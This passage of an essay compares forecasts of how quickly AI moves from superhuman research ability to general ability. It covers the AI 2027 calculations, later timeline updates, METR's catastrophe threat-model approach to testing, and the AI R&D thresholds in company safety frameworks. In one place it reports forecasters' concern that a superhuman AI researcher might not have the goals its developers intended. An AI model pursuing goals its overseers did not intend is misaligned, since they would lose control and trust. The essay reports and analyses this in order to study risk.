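In the last step, the speed-up grows from 250 to 2,000 along the way. If it grows exponentially as the research gets done, the time with AI is:

time = *H* × (1/*s*₁ − 1/*s*₂) / ln(*s*₂/*s*₁)

Here *H* is the number of years people alone would need, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the speed-ups at the start and end. With 95 years and speed-ups of 250 and 2,000, the answer is 0.16 years, or 58 days.

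The 95 years covers two kinds of improvement. The AI has to get further ahead of the best people and extend its lead from AI research to every other cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the second part is about half as big a jump as going from superhuman to superintelligent researcher. They expect many research skills to transfer, so the AI wouldn't have to be much more capable to succeed at other tasks, especially if its training environments taught general skills. This is the transfer reading, and they offer no measurements to support it. Newman wrote in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that he couldn't interpret the argument for this second part.

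Under their central estimates, the guess adds little time. They assume that automating a median researcher takes 10 years of human research and that reaching the superhuman one takes five more, so total research grows by half. A jump twice as large requires the total to grow by half twice, from 15 years to about 34. The final step is one and a half jumps of that larger size, which brings the total to about 114 years. This adds 80 years, reasonably close to the 95 that their simulation produced. The guessed half a jump accounts for between 17 and 38 of those 80 years, depending on whether it comes first or last. With the AI speed-up, extending the AI's superiority from AI research to every other cognitive task takes between 12 and 20 days.

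Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast is very uncertain. Their 80% range is 2.4 years to a million years for people alone, and 0.01 to more than 100 years with AI. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

This calculation has no separate term for gathering data. It counts data as part of software, so in principle the 95 years includes the time people would need to collect it. But the speed-up then applies to collecting data too. A year spent waiting to see how a supply contract turns out counts as 35 hours at the start of the step and less than four and a half hours at the end.

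They have two replies to the objection that some work, such as gathering data from people, can't go faster. Synthetic data will probably reduce the need for such work, and an AI that chooses much better experiments can make progress faster even if each experiment takes just as long. The second reply is good for AI research and partly applies to factories. Choosing better what to record at a plant could reduce the number of rounds in the earlier delay formula, but wouldn't shorten the feedback time in each round.

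Kokotajlo and Lifland do consider a shortage of practice material in the first step. They give a 55% chance that the first superhuman coder won't be a superhuman researcher because its training environments didn't teach it the necessary skills. They say it seems really hard to determine the right answer for tasks such as predicting which research will succeed, and they estimate that people would need years to build the missing environments. The step covering all the other professions has no similar allowance, which is odd if one profession's skills might need years of work on new environments.

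Forecasters can correct this omission by dividing the remaining time by the speed-up and then adding the wait for data. If gathering the data took a year, the last step would take about 14 months instead of two. The path from superhuman coder to superintelligence, which Kokotajlo and Lifland put at about a year, would take about two years. If gathering the data took 20 years, the speed-up would hardly matter.

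The scenario also treats the physical economy separately. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland told the podcast host Daniel Filan that superintelligence arrives in 2027 and an "industrial explosion" follows in 2028, when AIs build robots that build more robots. But managing a plant is mostly a cognitive task, so the superintelligence of 2027 should already do it better than any human manager.

### The AI Futures Model

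The group replaced these calculations with a new model in December 2025. AI Futures Project reported that the new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The superhuman AI researcher comes next, followed by what the group calls top-expert-dominating AI, which matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

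One of the group's methods for estimating when the automated coder will arrive uses how much AI speeds up programming. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Two other methods, based on company revenue and on the length of tasks that AI can do, gave similar dates.

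After that, the forecast depends on whether progress accelerates. For it to accelerate, each improvement in software efficiency must raise the AI's research ability by more than it raises the research needed for the next improvement. Suppose each doubling of efficiency makes the AI researchers 1.5 times as productive, while the next doubling takes 1.2 times as much research. Each doubling then takes 80% as long as the one before. If the first takes four months, ten take about 18 months. If the 1.5 and 1.2 are swapped, each doubling takes 25% longer than the last, and ten take about 11 years.

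People disagree a lot about these returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland's AI 2027 estimates imply that each doubling of total research effort produces about four doublings in the value of AI research labour, and any figure above one means acceleration. They reported in 2025 that Davidson's latest figure was 1.2. Most of the difference comes from how they account for new abilities. Davidson mainly measured how much less computing it takes to match an old model, then doubled the result to allow for abilities that old methods couldn't reach. Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling it isn't enough, and point out that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best programs.

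Neither side of the acceleration condition includes a wait for real-world data. In the August update from AI Futures Project, Lifland acknowledged that the model implicitly assumes that data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress, so if AI researchers in the model make algorithms improve ten times as fast, data does too. He guessed that modelling data separately would lengthen the forecast "a bit", at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data.

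That may be reasonable for the coding forecast he was adjusting, since AI companies can produce their own coding practice tasks. It is much less reasonable for the step from research to everything else, because faster algorithmic progress doesn't give a company more plants to record or make their contracts finish sooner.

The August version does include one real delay, since a software improvement now has no effect until the company has trained a new model with it. This makes very fast progress less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, added a rougher correction to his own forecast. In a quarter of his simulations, he required at least six months between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI, to allow for sequential steps that the model might have missed. Lifland instead sped up this part of the forecast, mainly because AI would also automate chip design, chip production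 and the wider economy. Automating the wider economy would provide more data, but it would also require much of the real-world learning that the model leaves out.

### The latest dates

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts have changed quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

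METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

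All of the forecasters, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their estimates of the chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028 are between 35% and 65%. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore now expect an AI that can do all of AI research to arrive earlier than the date they gave in April for full automation of coding.

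These numbers imply a short delay. An AI that matches top experts at virtually everything could also do AI research. So even the most cautious forecaster must think that, if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, there is at least a 35% chance of general ability by the end of that year. If that forecaster sees a 70% chance of the AI researcher arriving by then, the chance that general ability follows in time is 50%.

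The new evidence has little to do with that delay, because none of it measures how well AI learns jobs outside AI companies. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated trends in research taste, the self-reported productivity of staff, and the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks that AI has automated. Most of these methods gave a date in the second half of 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, though the productivity trend gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median was February 2027. The forecast for general ability moved earlier mostly because the model ties it to research ability.

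Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under", in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He also assumes that general ability would follow quickly, because the researcher could build better AIs. He reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, which is sooner than Patel's forecast for on-the-job learning implied a year ago.

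### Which assumptions produce the gaps

The forecasts start and stop the clock at different points, which makes them look further apart than they are:

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superintelligent AI researcher | Superintelligence at every cognitive task | About two months |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | At least a 35% chance that it ends in 2027, if the researcher arrives that year |
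| Forethought, September 2026 | End of the software intelligence explosion | Most work in competitive industries automated | Up to a year |
| Reed | AI improving itself in a data centre | AI superhuman at most of what people do | No fast route without work across the economy |

The difference between two months and a year comes mainly from assumptions about how well research skills transfer to other jobs. In AI 2027, the AI that excels at research already has many of the skills it needs elsewhere. Davidson expects the trained model to transfer poorly, so his forecast for Forethought includes time to collect data about each job. He also measures to a later point, when AI has automated the work, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland measure to when an AI exists that could do it. An AI could be capable of running a bakery months before any bakery used it. The forecasts are therefore partly compatible,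 since a year of adoption could follow two months of research.

The much larger difference between Davidson and Reed comes mainly from what they expect of the learning algorithm. Davidson forecasts a year only by assuming that AI researchers will find one that learns real jobs about as efficiently as people do. Reed doubts that they could find one, or that it would be enough. Without that assumption, Davidson's forecast would be close to Reed's. Access to data matters less, though it could turn one year into several outside the competitive industries that Davidson's guess covers.

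### Why safety testers watch AI research

People who test AI for dangerous abilities also have reason to care how soon other skills follow research skill. Beth Barnes, who co-founded METR, described their method to Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024). Testers start with a story of how an AI could cause a catastrophe and work out what the AI would have to do at each stage. They then turn those activities into tasks they can run repeatedly. If the AI can't do the tasks even after testers try hard to bring out its abilities, they have some evidence that it can't cause that catastrophe.

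Barnes argued that a model able to improve itself could soon gain other dangerous abilities, so a test that failed to find them would no longer be reassuring. For example, testers might find that a model can't plan an attack on a power grid. If the model can improve itself, that result might be out of date within weeks. Otherwise, the result should hold until the developer trains a better model or someone finds a much better way to use the current one. Testers can therefore use a test of AI R&D to judge how long their other results are likely to remain valid.

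Her argument holds if the model could train itself, or a successor, for the dangerous task, which is the training reading. It doesn't require research skill to transfer to any other task, or the model to be able to learn every job. A model that could quickly learn to attack a factory would be a serious danger even if it could never run one.

AI R&D is also relatively practical to test. Barnes said that tests involving people or the physical world are slow, expensive and hard to reset and repeat. Most AI research takes place on computers, so testers avoid many of these problems. One task she described was to make a model run more efficiently, by as much as a top engineer could in a day. But only a few people have the expertise to design and check such tasks, and the results can mislead. An Anthropic engineer who tried one spent all the available time on an ambitious idea that didn't work,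 and so scored nothing.

Barnes also wanted a way to show that a model could not be trained to do something, such as a key decision that it failed to learn from a set of examples. But as far as she could see, a model would usually do about as well as people if someone could collect a reasonably large set of examples. This supports the training reading for tasks where the examples exist, but leaves open how long it would take to collect them for other tasks.

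### Thresholds in company rules

The leading companies include AI R&D in their safety rules. They revise these rules often, and the details below come from versions published in 2025.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed AI self-improvement alongside hacking and biological and chemical weapons. A model reached the "high" level if it helped each of the company's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reached the "critical" level if it could fully automate AI R&D. One sign of this was a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

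Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set its first threshold for AI research at an AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Once a model crossed it, the company had to strengthen security and make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The second threshold was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, to roughly two years' worth in one year. Google DeepMind had one threshold for substantially accelerating AI progress and another for fully automating the work of any Google team focused on improving AI.

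These thresholds all measure research ability or the speed of research. None specifies how soon other abilities should follow, and the rules would make sense even if most other abilities followed slowly. A thief who stole such a model could use it to catch up in AI research even if it couldn't negotiate a supply contract. Lifland and colleagues give the risk of theft as one reason to pause or slow development now. They think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model's weights too. They also think the companies aren't on track to ensure that such an AI has the goals its developers intended.

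Reed objects to the focus on automated AI research. If AI has to learn most jobs by doing them, crossing a research threshold doesn't mean that it will soon be able to do everything else. People who watch only for that threshold could also miss what AI is learning through its use in particular industries. For example, a military that gave an AI years of battlefield data could end up with a dangerous specialist that had no special talent for AI research.

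His objection is strongest for dangers that require slow, real-world practice. Developing a biological weapon, for instance, can involve laboratory work that fails for reasons nobody wrote down. If an AI crossed a company's research threshold, governments might still have months or years before it mastered that work. Hacking requires no such practice, so an AI could become a dangerous hacker before it reached any research threshold, and companies have to test for hacking ability directly.
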